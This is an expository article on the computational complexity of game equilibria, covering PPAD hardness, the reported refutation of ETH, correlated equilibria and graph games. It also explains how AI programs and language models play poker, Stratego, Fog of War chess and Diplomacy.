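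In the penalty game, this could start with the kicker shooting left. The goalkeeper's best response is to dive left, and the kicker's best response to that is to shoot right. So the kicker shoots each way half the time while the goalkeeper always dives left. The kicker scores 55% of the time but could score 80% by always shooting right. This is therefore a 0.25-approximate equilibrium, but it isn't a good prediction of how anyone would play.

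The best polynomial-time guarantee for two players has improved slowly, from 0.3393 in 2007 to 1/3 in 2023 and about 0.3095 in 2026, according to Deng and colleagues. The absurd penalty strategies would still count as an approximate equilibrium at 0.3095. For three players the best guarantee is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the number of players grows. Every set of strategies is a 1-approximate equilibrium, so a guarantee near 1 rules out almost nothing.

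### A matching lower bound

For years, the main open question in the field was whether polynomial-time methods could find ε-approximate Nash equilibria for every fixed ε above zero. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that they can't, assuming a conjecture called PPAD-ETH. It states that End-of-Line, the path-following problem that defines PPAD, takes time $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(n)}$, where $n$ is the size of the circuits given as input. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by a factor of some power of $\log n$.

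Rubinstein translated End-of-Line into a two-player game whose approximate equilibria can be used to find the end of a path. The game has about $N = 2^{\sqrt{n}}$ actions per player, so if $n$ is 10,000, $N$ is about $2^{100}$. Under the conjecture, End-of-Line then takes about $2^{10000}$ steps, which is $(2^{100})^{100}$, or $N^{\log_2 N}$. An algorithm that found approximate equilibria much faster than $N^{\log N}$ would therefore solve End-of-Line faster than the conjecture allows. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's search takes about $N^{\log N}$ steps, so it is nearly as fast as possible if the conjecture is true.

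The older PPAD-completeness proof doesn't give this result because a fixed error is large enough to make its thin tubes indistinguishable. Rubinstein wrote each point of the path in an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a scratched disc still play, so that even neighbouring points on a path are far apart. The two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a point. Alice earns more the closer she is to Bob's point, and Bob earns more the closer he is to where a certain function sends Alice's point. They both earn as much as they can only if they choose the same point and the function sends that point to itself. Such points exist only at the ends of paths.

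The theorem shows only that the problem is hard for some ε above zero, which may be tiny. For two players, we don't know how hard the problem is between that ε and 0.3095. If a negotiator would be happy to come within 5% of a best response, we can't tell from the algorithms or the lower bound whether a suitable equilibrium is easy to find.

The range closes if the game can have more players. Deng and colleagues showed in October 2026 how to turn a game in which small errors are hard to achieve into one in which even large errors are hard to achieve. In the new game, each player submits a list with one possible outcome of the old game for each of several rounds. In every round, a filter scores the outcomes by how well their actions would do against the mixture of outcomes that all players submitted, and it marks down lists with low scores. A player gets 1 if their list is never marked down,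 and 0 otherwise.

The filter is strict enough that few lists can pass, so the average payoff is close to 0. But if none of the mixtures is close to an equilibrium of the old game, every round contains many clearly inferior outcomes for the filter to mark down, and a list of the best outcomes almost certainly passes. Every player could then gain nearly 1 by switching to that list. So unless nearly every player can gain that much, an algorithm can extract an approximate equilibrium of the old game from the players' strategies.

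Under PPAD-ETH, finding even a 0.99-approximate equilibrium therefore takes quasipolynomial time in some games with a fixed number of players. This is true even if the equilibrium is allowed to leave 99% of the players arbitrarily dissatisfied. Approximation doesn't avoid the hardness in general, although the games in the proof are as artificial as the nice-and-mean game.

Some limits don't depend on any conjecture. Rubinstein also proved that in games with $n$ players, an algorithm that can only look up individual payoffs needs a number of lookups exponential in $n$ to find an approximate equilibrium. Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein later proved that if each player knows only their own payoffs, the players must exchange exponentially many bits to find an approximate equilibrium, however much computing power they have. But the full payoff table of such a game is itself exponentially large,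 and most games that people care about have enough structure that nobody would need to read the table entry by entry.

### Which conjectures have moved

A hardness theorem is only as reliable as its assumptions. News about two of the relevant assumptions appeared within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026.

The first was PCP-for-PPAD. A PCP, or "probabilistically checkable proof", is written so redundantly that a reader who checks a few random places will probably notice any mistake. Theorists used such proofs decades ago to show that many NP-complete problems are hard to solve even approximately. For PPAD, the relevant problem is to find numbers that satisfy a network of gates, like the gadgets that add, multiply and compare players' probabilities. Satisfying every gate approximately was already known to be hard. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture says that the problem is still hard if a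 small fixed fraction of the gates may fail completely. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed it in 2016, hoping to use it for two-player games, but Rubinstein found a proof that didn't need it.

OpenAI has now announced a proof of a strong version of the conjecture, in which the translation from End-of-Line barely increases the size of the problem. The proof appears in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by one of the company's internal models. The results are at different stages of verification.

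Several results about markets depend on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which buyers with fixed budgets want the best bundle of goods they can afford. The task is to find prices at which everything sells and each buyer gets a bundle nearly as good as the best. The paper proves that this is PPAD-hard for some fixed margin of error if the conjecture is true, and that in a broad class of markets it can be hard only if the conjecture is true. If buyers will accept bundles half as good as the best, a polynomial-time method exists. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) uses the same conjecture to extend a hardness result from tiny errors to fixed ones, for markets in which people use play money to buy chances of getting a place. It mentions OpenAI's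 announcement but still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis.

Even if the proof holds up, these results still depend on PPAD problems being hard. PCP-for-PPAD implies only that approximating some of them is as hard as solving them, which would be true even if they were all easy.

The other was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which had stood since 1999 until Anthropic and OpenAI refuted it in October. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that Anthropic's model found the core of its algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). By late November there was also an elementary proof, which Cook described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

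PPAD-ETH survives because the tilde in its bound, $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(n)}$, hides logarithmic factors. ETH was the conjecture that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time $2^{cn}$ for some fixed $c$ above zero. The new algorithms take time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, so they divide the exponent by a bit less than $\sqrt{\log n}$. Deng and colleagues point out that PPAD-ETH as originally stated already allows savings of this size. A stricter version with a bound of $2^{cn}$ would have been refuted too, since any End-of-Line problem can be written as a 3-SAT problem of about the same size.

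The conjecture now looks less secure, though. Rubinstein thought a refutation unlikely, partly because an algorithm that can only run the circuits on chosen inputs, without examining their structure, provably needs exponential time. But a 3-SAT algorithm that can only test complete assignments one at a time may also have to try all $2^n$ of them. Algorithms that exploit the structure of the formula refuted ETH, and a future algorithm might do something similar with the circuits in End-of-Line.

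### What remains of results that assumed ETH

Braverman and colleagues had assumed ETH itself. They proved that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff takes quasipolynomial time.

Braverman and colleagues' proof starts with a referee who tests whether a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. The referee questions two partners separately, asking each to fill in about $\sqrt{n}$ parts of the solution. The two sets of questions probably have some constraint in common, for the same reason that two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday. If the partners' answers break that constraint, the referee catches them. The proof then turns this test into a game with about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ actions. If the puzzle has a solution, some equilibrium gives both players the full payoff; otherwise, every approximate equilibrium gives them much less.

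The translation is still correct, but it no longer gives a lower bound, because the assumption about 3-SAT is false. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues recommend replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under SH, satisfiability problems of length $L$ can't be solved in time $2^{L^{1-δ}}$ for any fixed δ above zero. Refuting SH would require an algorithm that divides the exponent by a power of $L$, but the new algorithms divide it only by about the square root of a logarithm.

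Brunner and colleagues proved that most lower bounds that rely on ETH also hold under SH, with a very slightly smaller exponent. Their method also covers translations that take more than polynomial time, such as the one from 3-SAT used here. If an algorithm could find high-payoff approximate equilibria in time $N^{(\log N)^{1-δ}}$, where $N = 2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is the number of actions, it could be used to solve 3-SAT in about $2^{n^{1-δ/2}}$ steps, which is impossible under SH. So if SH is true, there is still no polynomial-time algorithm for finding these equilibria.

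Not everyone accepts the replacement. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists are still debating whether an equivalent form of SH is reasonable, and Brunner and colleagues discuss weaker hypotheses to use if SH fails as well. In an older argument that doesn't involve ETH, Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer showed that approximate equilibria with high payoffs are hard to find if it is hard to find a large group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a random network.

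### Asymptotic and practical change

Below Szeider's threshold of $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search, which already puts its benefits out of practical reach. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) asked instead how large an input has to be before the proof guarantees any speed-up over trying all $2^n$ assignments.

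The number of variables above which the algorithm's general guarantee beats exhaustive search depends on the constant hidden in the $O$ of the running time. If the constant were 2, that number would be about $10^{32}$. If it were 3, the number would be $10^{126}$, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and if it were 10, about $10^{3517}$. Dias and Lima then worked out the constants from the proof for puzzles with at most a few clauses per variable. For these puzzles, the guarantee helps only if the number of variables and clauses, when written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

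Later algorithms may have better constants, so these figures don't guarantee that 3-SAT will stay slow in practice. Hardness theorems also leave a gap between asymptotic and practical speed. A proof that finding approximate equilibria takes about $N^{\log N}$ steps describes how the difficulty grows, but not how hard a game of a particular size is. In both cases, determining the practical difficulty requires working out the constants or running experiments.

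### Games on graphs

The theoretical change in 2026 was larger for another family of games. In a mean-payoff game, two players move a token along the arrows of a network. Each point belongs to one of the players, who chooses the next arrow when the token is there. Every arrow has a number, and one player wants a high long-run average along the token's path while the other wants a low one. A stochastic game also has points where chance chooses the arrow. In a parity game, the numbers are on the points, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that comes up infinitely often is even or odd. Engineers use parity games to check whether a controller can keep a machine working properly whatever its surroundings do.

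These are two-player zero-sum games with no hidden information, but their payoff tables, like that of chess, are too large for linear programming. For example, a player who owns 100 points with two arrows each has $2^{100}$ plans.

*Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm that takes about $n^{\log m + 6}$ steps on a parity game with $n$ points and $m$ different numbers. Earlier methods took about $n^{\sqrt{n}}$. With 10,000 points and 16 numbers, the new algorithm cuts the steps from about $10^{400}$ to $10^{40}$. The methods that followed did not seem to extend to mean-payoff games, but the *OpenAI Math Collection* now includes quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games.

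Theorists never had strong evidence that these games were hard. Whichever player wins, there is a short proof of it, so deciding the winner is very unlikely to be NP-complete. The problem belongs to PPAD, but nobody has shown that it is PPAD-complete, so the new algorithms have no consequences for Nash equilibria. A quasipolynomial algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem, by contrast, would refute PPAD-ETH. People who cite hard games as a limit on AI should therefore check whether there is a completeness proof or only failed attempts to find a fast algorithm.

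### Correlated equilibrium

Another way to avoid the hardness is to change what counts as a solution. In a correlated equilibrium, the trusted device that instructs the players is in effect running a lottery over outcomes. In the game of chicken, the lottery consists of four probabilities:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver dares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First driver swerves | $a$ | $b$ |
| First driver dares | $c$ | $d$ |

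As before, if one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 1 and the other gets −5. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if both dare. Suppose the device tells the first driver to swerve. The second driver has then been told to swerve or to dare with probabilities in the ratio $a$ to $b$. Obeying is worth $-5b$ and disobeying is worth $a - 10b$, so the first driver will obey if $a \le 5b$. When told to dare, the first driver will obey if $c \ge 5d$. The second driver will obey an instruction to swerve if $a \le 5c$ and an instruction to dare if $b \ge 5d$.

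All four conditions are linear, so a computer can find the best lottery by linear programming. Here it is $a = 5/7$, $b = c = 1/7$ and $d = 0$, which gives each driver about −0.57 on average, compared with −0.83 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise. In a Nash equilibrium the drivers choose independently, so each of the four probabilities must be a product of two unknown numbers. A correlated equilibrium doesn't have to meet that requirement, so there is no need to search for the right supports. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so at least one correlated equilibrium always exists.

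With $n$ actions per player, the linear program has $n^2$ probabilities and $2n(n-1)$ conditions, which is manageable. But in many games a player's strategy is a long combination of choices. A poker player who may face 100 situations with three options in each has about $5 \times 10^{47}$ complete plans, and the linear program has a probability for every pair of plans. Whether correlated equilibria remain easy to compute in such games was a major open problem until late 2026.

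In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (October 2026), Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues studied polytope games, where a strategy is a point in a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. For example, a strategy could be a way of dividing a budget among hundreds of projects, with limits on each. They proved that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard if the answer must be a list of outcomes whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the game. The result holds when the allowed error is exponentially small. It also holds when the error shrinks only polynomially, if one assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

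The proof replaces fixed points with what Anagnostides and colleagues call fixed sets. These are finite sets in which every point is a weighted average of the places where a function sends the set's points. A cycle is a simple example. If we slow the function down, so that it moves each point only a small fraction of the way, the points of a short cycle must be close together. Since the movements around a cycle cancel out, the function must hardly move any of these points. So a short enough cycle gives an approximate fixed point, which is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium. For general fixed sets, the proof needs several speeds at once. The number of points must be limited, because applying the function about 1/ε times and keeping all the points along the way is enough to produce an approximate fixed set.

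In November, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) studied extensive-form games in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*. In these games, such as card games, players move in turn and may not see everything, and the possible moves are written as a tree. The device gives each player a complete plan before the game starts. The researchers proved that finding such an equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players who remember what they have seen and done, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game. The problem is PPAD-complete even for two players when the number of outcomes in the lottery is subject to certain limits, roughly the square of the size of the game. It could still be easy without such a limit.

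Finding a good correlated equilibrium in these games is far harder. Cheval and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Horn that deciding whether one exists with a total payoff above a given target is EXPTIME-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Theorists have proved that some of those problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Unlike the results about Nash equilibria, this one would therefore rule out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P equalled NP.

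Approximation helps here, because polynomial-time algorithms can find an approximate correlated equilibrium of an extensive-form game for any fixed error. If the correlation device reveals its instructions one move at a time instead of giving out complete plans at the start, each player knows less about the others' instructions, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find an exact equilibrium.

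## How do machines beat people at games that are intractable to solve?

Nobody knows whether White can force a win at chess, but computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. Programs have since overtaken people at Go, several forms of poker, and war games in which each side hides its pieces. All of these games are too large to solve, and theorists have proved that generalised versions of some have no efficient solution.

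### How hard is perfect play?

An ordinary chessboard has 64 squares, so the game has a fixed number of positions, and a large enough table could list the best move in each. To study how the difficulty grows, theorists extend chess to boards of $n \times n$ squares, with one king per side and more of the other pieces on larger boards. The problem is to decide whether the player to move in a given position can force a win. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P equals NP.

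Bläser and Czerner (2026) explain in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* that the complexity of chess on larger boards depends on the rules for ending a game. Standard chess allows a draw after fifty moves without progress. With a similar rule for larger boards, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. (Theorists believe that these problems are outside P, but haven't proved it.) If the rules instead forbid any position from occurring twice, the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete, or among the hardest that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A ban on repetition makes every game finite, but players must keep track of all the earlier positions.

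Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. Its complexity under Chinese rules, which forbid repeated positions, is still unknown after more than 40 years. Bläser and Czerner proved that this version is EXPSPACE-complete if the input includes a small circuit that reports which positions have already occurred.

Hidden information makes games harder. Jones (1977), in *Blindfold Games are Harder than Games with Perfect Information*, studied a simple game in which players move a token around a network. Analysing it takes only polynomial time if both players can see everything, but the blindfold version needs polynomial space. Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, showed that the hardest two-player games with hidden information are complete for doubly exponential time. This is roughly because a player who can't see the true position has to reason about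 the set of positions it might be. If ten bits describe a position, there are 1,024 positions but about $10^{308}$ sets of positions.

Even allies have trouble planning if they can't share what they see. Suppose two rescuers search a building without radios. Each chooses between two actions at every step and observes one of two things between steps. A five-step plan must specify an action for each of 31 possible observation histories, so each rescuer has $2^{31}$ plans, or about two billion, and the best plan for one depends on the other's. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that finding the best joint plan for two or more agents is NEXP-complete, where NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP, so this problem, too, provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

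Communication can make planning much easier. A lone planner who sees everything can find the best plan in polynomial time, while one with a partial view faces a PSPACE-complete problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the further jump to NEXP comes from the lack of shared information, so a channel that makes all observations public removes it. Special structure can also help. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of cooperative problems that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P.

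The hardest case is a team playing against an opponent when teammates have different information. *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* shows that such games can be undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine the winner in every case, however long it runs. The proofs resemble the test Braverman and colleagues used, in which two partners are questioned separately. Teammates must independently recite the steps of a computer program, and they can win only if the program eventually reaches a certain result. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will do so. According to *Characterizing the Decidability of Finite State Automata Team Games with Communication* (2022), some team games stay undecidable even if teammates can exchange limited messages.

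| Problem | Input | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess with a draw rule | Position on an $n \times n$ board | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess without one; Go under Japanese rules | Position on an $n \times n$ board | EXPTIME-complete |
| Chess with no repetition | Position on an $n \times n$ board | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Cooperation with separate observations | Table of states, actions and observations, and a number of steps | NEXP-complete |
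| Hardest two-player games with hidden information | Starting position | Complete for doubly exponential time |
| Team games with hidden information | Description of the game | Undecidable in general |

These are worst-case results, and the worst cases may not arise in actual play. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein doubted that players could reach the chess positions in their proof from any reasonable start. Undecidability also requires a game that can go on without limit, whereas a hand of bridge ends after 52 cards. *The Computational Complexity of Portal and Other 3D Video Games* (2016) says that its authors knew of no common or natural game that anyone had shown to be undecidable.

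### Solving a game from its tree

The input for chess is a short description of a position. Two-player zero-sum games are easy to solve if the input is instead the whole game tree, which lists every way the game could go. When both players see everything, a computer can work backwards from the final positions. Games with hidden information require a different method, which Kuhn poker is small enough to illustrate.

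Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Player 1 can pass or bet another chip, and then player 2 can do the same. A player who passes after a bet gives up the pot. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1 gets a second turn. When both have passed or both have bet, the higher card wins.

*Computation of Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum extensive-form games* (Farina, 2023) uses this game to compare two ways of writing a strategy. The obvious way is to list complete plans. For each of the three cards, player 1 can bet, pass and then give up if player 2 bets, or pass and then match the bet. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans. Player 2 has 64, and linear programming on the 27 × 64 table gives an equilibrium. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of cards. With 52 different cards, player 1 would have $3^{52}$ plans, or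 about $6 \times 10^{24}$.

The better way is the sequence form, which gives a probability to each sequence of a player's own actions. Suppose player 1, holding a 2, passes 80% of the time and then matches a bet 25% of the time. The sequence "pass, then match" gets a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. For each card, the probabilities have to satisfy two conditions:

$$x_{\text{pass}} + x_{\text{bet}} = 1, \qquad x_{\text{pass, give up}} + x_{\text{pass, match}} = x_{\text{pass}}.$$

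Both are linear. The chance of reaching any particular end of the game is the chance of the deal times one number for each player, so each player's expected payoff is also linear in their own numbers, which is enough to use linear programming. Player 1 has only four numbers per card, or 12 in Kuhn poker and 208 with 52 cards.

In general, the linear program grows in proportion to the tree, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The method requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done. Without it, several sequences could lead to the same decision, and the conditions above would no longer describe a strategy correctly.

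The tree of a real game is enormous. Nebel and Mattmüller's *Game Theory* gives about $10^{47}$ distinct positions for chess. For hidden-information games, the relevant number is the count of information sets, which are the situations a player can tell apart. Kuhn poker has 12. Two-player Texas hold'em has about $10^{14}$ if the bet sizes are fixed, and about $10^{161}$ in the no-limit version with deep stacks of chips. No computer could even write down the linear program for the no-limit version.

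### Learning from regret

Most strong poker programs have used a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, start with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose someone plays rock against paper and loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn, which is a dollar better, and scissors would have won a dollar, which is two dollars better. The player's regrets are therefore 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching chooses the next action in proportion to the total regrets so far, ignoring any negative ones:

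$$\text{probability of } a = \frac{\max(R(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b), 0)}.$$

The player now chooses paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time. If no action has a positive total, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

An opponent who knew the method could do the same calculations and exploit the resulting strategy. Programs therefore use regret matching while playing against themselves many times, and average all the strategies they used along the way.

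CFR does this at every information set in a game tree. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker holds a 1, the worst card. In the first round of learning, both players choose every action half the time. If player 1 bets, player 2 either gives up and loses one chip or matches the bet and wins two. So betting is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 chips. If player 1 passes, player 2 either passes too and wins one chip or bets. After a bet, player 1 loses one chip by giving up or two by matching it. Passing is worth −0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −1.25 chips. The average of the two values is −0.875, so the regret is 0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing.

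In the second round, player 1 always bets with a 1. But player 2 has also learned from the first round and now always matches a bet when holding a 2 or a 3, so betting loses two chips. Passing would have lost only one, because player 1 has learned to give up with a 1 when player 2 bets. The new regrets are 1 for passing and 0 for betting.

| | Chance of betting with a 1 | Total regret for betting | Total regret for passing |
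| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 50% | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Round 2 | 100% | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Round 3 | 37.5% | | |

CFR also weights each regret by the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision if the player did everything possible to reach it. For player 1's first decision with a 1, the weight is one third in every round, so it makes no difference in the table. For later decisions, the weight depends on how often the opponent makes the choices that lead there.

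The program's strategy can vary widely from round to round, but Neller and Lanctot stress that its average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. In Kuhn poker, the program learns from the payoffs alone how often to bluff. In the game's equilibria, player 1 bets with a 1 at most a third of the time, and bets with a 3 three times as often as with a 1. Player 2 wins about 0.056 chips per hand on average.

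### From limit to no-limit poker

In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster version of CFR to essentially solve two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The computation ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days. Their program, Cepheus, has very low exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses, relative to the minimax value, against an opponent who responds to it perfectly. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it. (The big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of a hand, and poker players use it as a unit.)

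Solving the no-limit version this way is infeasible. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2017, used CFR to find a strategy for a simplified game that treats similar hands and similar bets as the same. During play, it computed a more detailed strategy for the part of the real game it had reached. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that this took more than 15 million core-hours. Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands, by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands. A strong professional typically wins around 5, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a company that sells poker software.

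A program can easily work out one part of a chess game separately, because the best move depends only on the position. This is harder in poker, where the best move also depends on how the player would have acted with other cards. For example, a large bet reveals more about a player's hand if they make it only with good hands than if they would make it with any hand. Programs like Libratus dealt with this by keeping track of every hand that each player might hold, of which there are only 1,326 in hold'em.

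### Games with far more to hide

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the other player learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, so a program can't keep track of them all. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned through self-play alone and won most of its games against strong players on an online platform. But *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best human players were still better, even though the project had cost millions of dollars.

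Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It uses three neural networks: one arranges the pieces, another proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a third guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Self-play in hidden-information games tends to go in circles, because each strategy can be beaten by a counter-strategy, which can be beaten by another. To avoid this, Ataraxos starts training with large changes to its strategy and a strong penalty for becoming too extreme, then gradually reduces both. Before each move in a real game, it samples several plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out its options against them, and adjusts its strategy for that one decision.

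Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. The match took three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

Fog of War chess is ordinary chess except that players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) describe Obscuro, a program that plays it, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. A player may have to consider a million possible positions. If we add those the opponent might think possible, those the opponent might think the player thinks possible, and so on, the total can reach $10^{18}$.

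Obscuro ignores most of this. It picks at most a few hundred of the positions consistent with its observations and builds a small game tree from them. It finds an approximate equilibrium of that small game and extends the tree until time runs out. It drops positions that matter only after several rounds of "I know that you know" reasoning, which Zhang and Sandholm concede can in theory remove something relevant to the decision. Running on ordinary consumer hardware, Obscuro still beat the world's top-ranked player 16–4 and won 97 of 100 games against players of varying skill.

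Their experiments also show what made Obscuro strong. Doubling its time per move helped less as the time grew. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56.4% against a copy with half as much time, but with 16 seconds it scored only 52.3% against a copy with eight. Replacing its method of evaluating positions with a crude one weakened it far more, and the full program scored 81.9% against that version. Obscuro also randomises less than the equilibrium it computes would require. With this restriction, it scored 70.2% against a version that could randomise more freely, so following the computed equilibrium more closely made it play worse.

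A simpler approach works in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned by playing against itself, with rewards based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

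### More than two players

With three or more players, CFR may not approach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy wouldn't protect its player from losing anyway. Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player no-limit poker, therefore had no guarantee of being close to an equilibrium, but in 2019 it beat professionals by roughly 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Poker may be easier than most multiplayer games in this respect, because players often fold early and leave two opponents to compete for the pot, and the rules forbid alliances. Zhang and Sandholm also note that Pluribus wouldn't have been feasible without shortcuts specific to poker.

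The methods behind Ataraxos also work in cooperative and team games. In Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own and must help each other with a limited number of hints. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, two players team up against a third without seeing each other's cards. Sokota and colleagues built programs that outperformed the previous best in both games. Generalised versions of these games are closely related to the NEXP-complete and undecidable problems above, but neither the research nor the theorems show how close the programs come to perfect play.

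In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and can make and break private agreements. Meta's Cicero, from 2022, combined a language model for the negotiations with a planner for the moves. It played 40 games anonymously in an online league and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Its planner relied on records of human games to predict what the other players would do. A program trained only through self-play can develop habits that work well with copies of itself but not with people, who may have different ideas of what an alliance involves.

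General-purpose language models can now play full games of Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested 16 of them and had selected models play France in 20 games each against the same set of opponents. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics that models and people use, such as reassuring an ally, and how those tactics relate to success. Neither study is comparable to the Stratego match, in which a program faced the best human player over many games.

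### Language models at the poker table

Poker gives a clearer measure of how well general-purpose models handle hidden information. Provost and colleagues had various language models play 5,000 hands each against their company's program, GTO Wizard AI, which plays close to an equilibrium. The models had no tools and no poker-specific training. These are some of the losses, adjusted for luck:

| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
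| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | 65 |
| GPT-4 | 136 |
| A program that chooses at random | 285 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, played far better but still misread its own cards about 2% of the time. It also reraised before the first shared cards were dealt only when it had one of its best hands, so an attentive opponent could have guessed what it was holding.

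Li and colleagues gave newer models rules written by experienced poker players. The system identifies which of about 60 betting patterns and 23 hand types apply, shows the model the relevant advice, and rules out actions that make no sense. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, compared with 13.2 without it. The program that won the last annual computer poker competition, in 2018, lost 19.4 to the same opponent.

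Language models can also rely on other programs to play poker. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found that language models couldn't compete with traditional poker algorithms on their own, and built a system in which the model consults a solver. Newer models have since replaced all of those in these studies, so the figures probably understate what is possible now. Even if newer models play no better, a model that plays poker badly could win by writing a good poker program, since the methods are public.

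### Better than the opponent

None of the programs for the larger games came close to solving them, and most didn't study their opponents either. This is strong evidence that an agent can win without solving a game or predicting its opponents. It only has to make fewer serious mistakes than they do. In games as complicated as Stratego, even world champions apparently make enough mistakes for an imperfect program to win by a wide margin. We don't know how large the program's own mistakes are.

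Learning about an opponent can increase the margin. Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker always chooses at random. An equilibrium strategy for player 1 wins between 0.06 and 0.17 chips per hand from this opponent, depending on the equilibrium. The best response, betting with every card, wins 0.5. As in the penalty game, a best response to a known strategy is easy to find from a payoff table. For a two-player game in tree form, finding it takes one pass through the tree, although the tree for no-limit poker is too large even for that.

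Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is an action that an equilibrium strategy would never take and that loses even to an equilibrium player. A frequency mistake is a reasonable action that a player takes too often or too rarely. Always choosing rock in rock-paper-scissors is a frequency mistake. An opponent who chooses at random gains nothing from it, but one who notices can win every round by choosing paper. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so its winnings come only from value mistakes. An opponent who also exploited frequency mistakes would presumably beat the language models by more.

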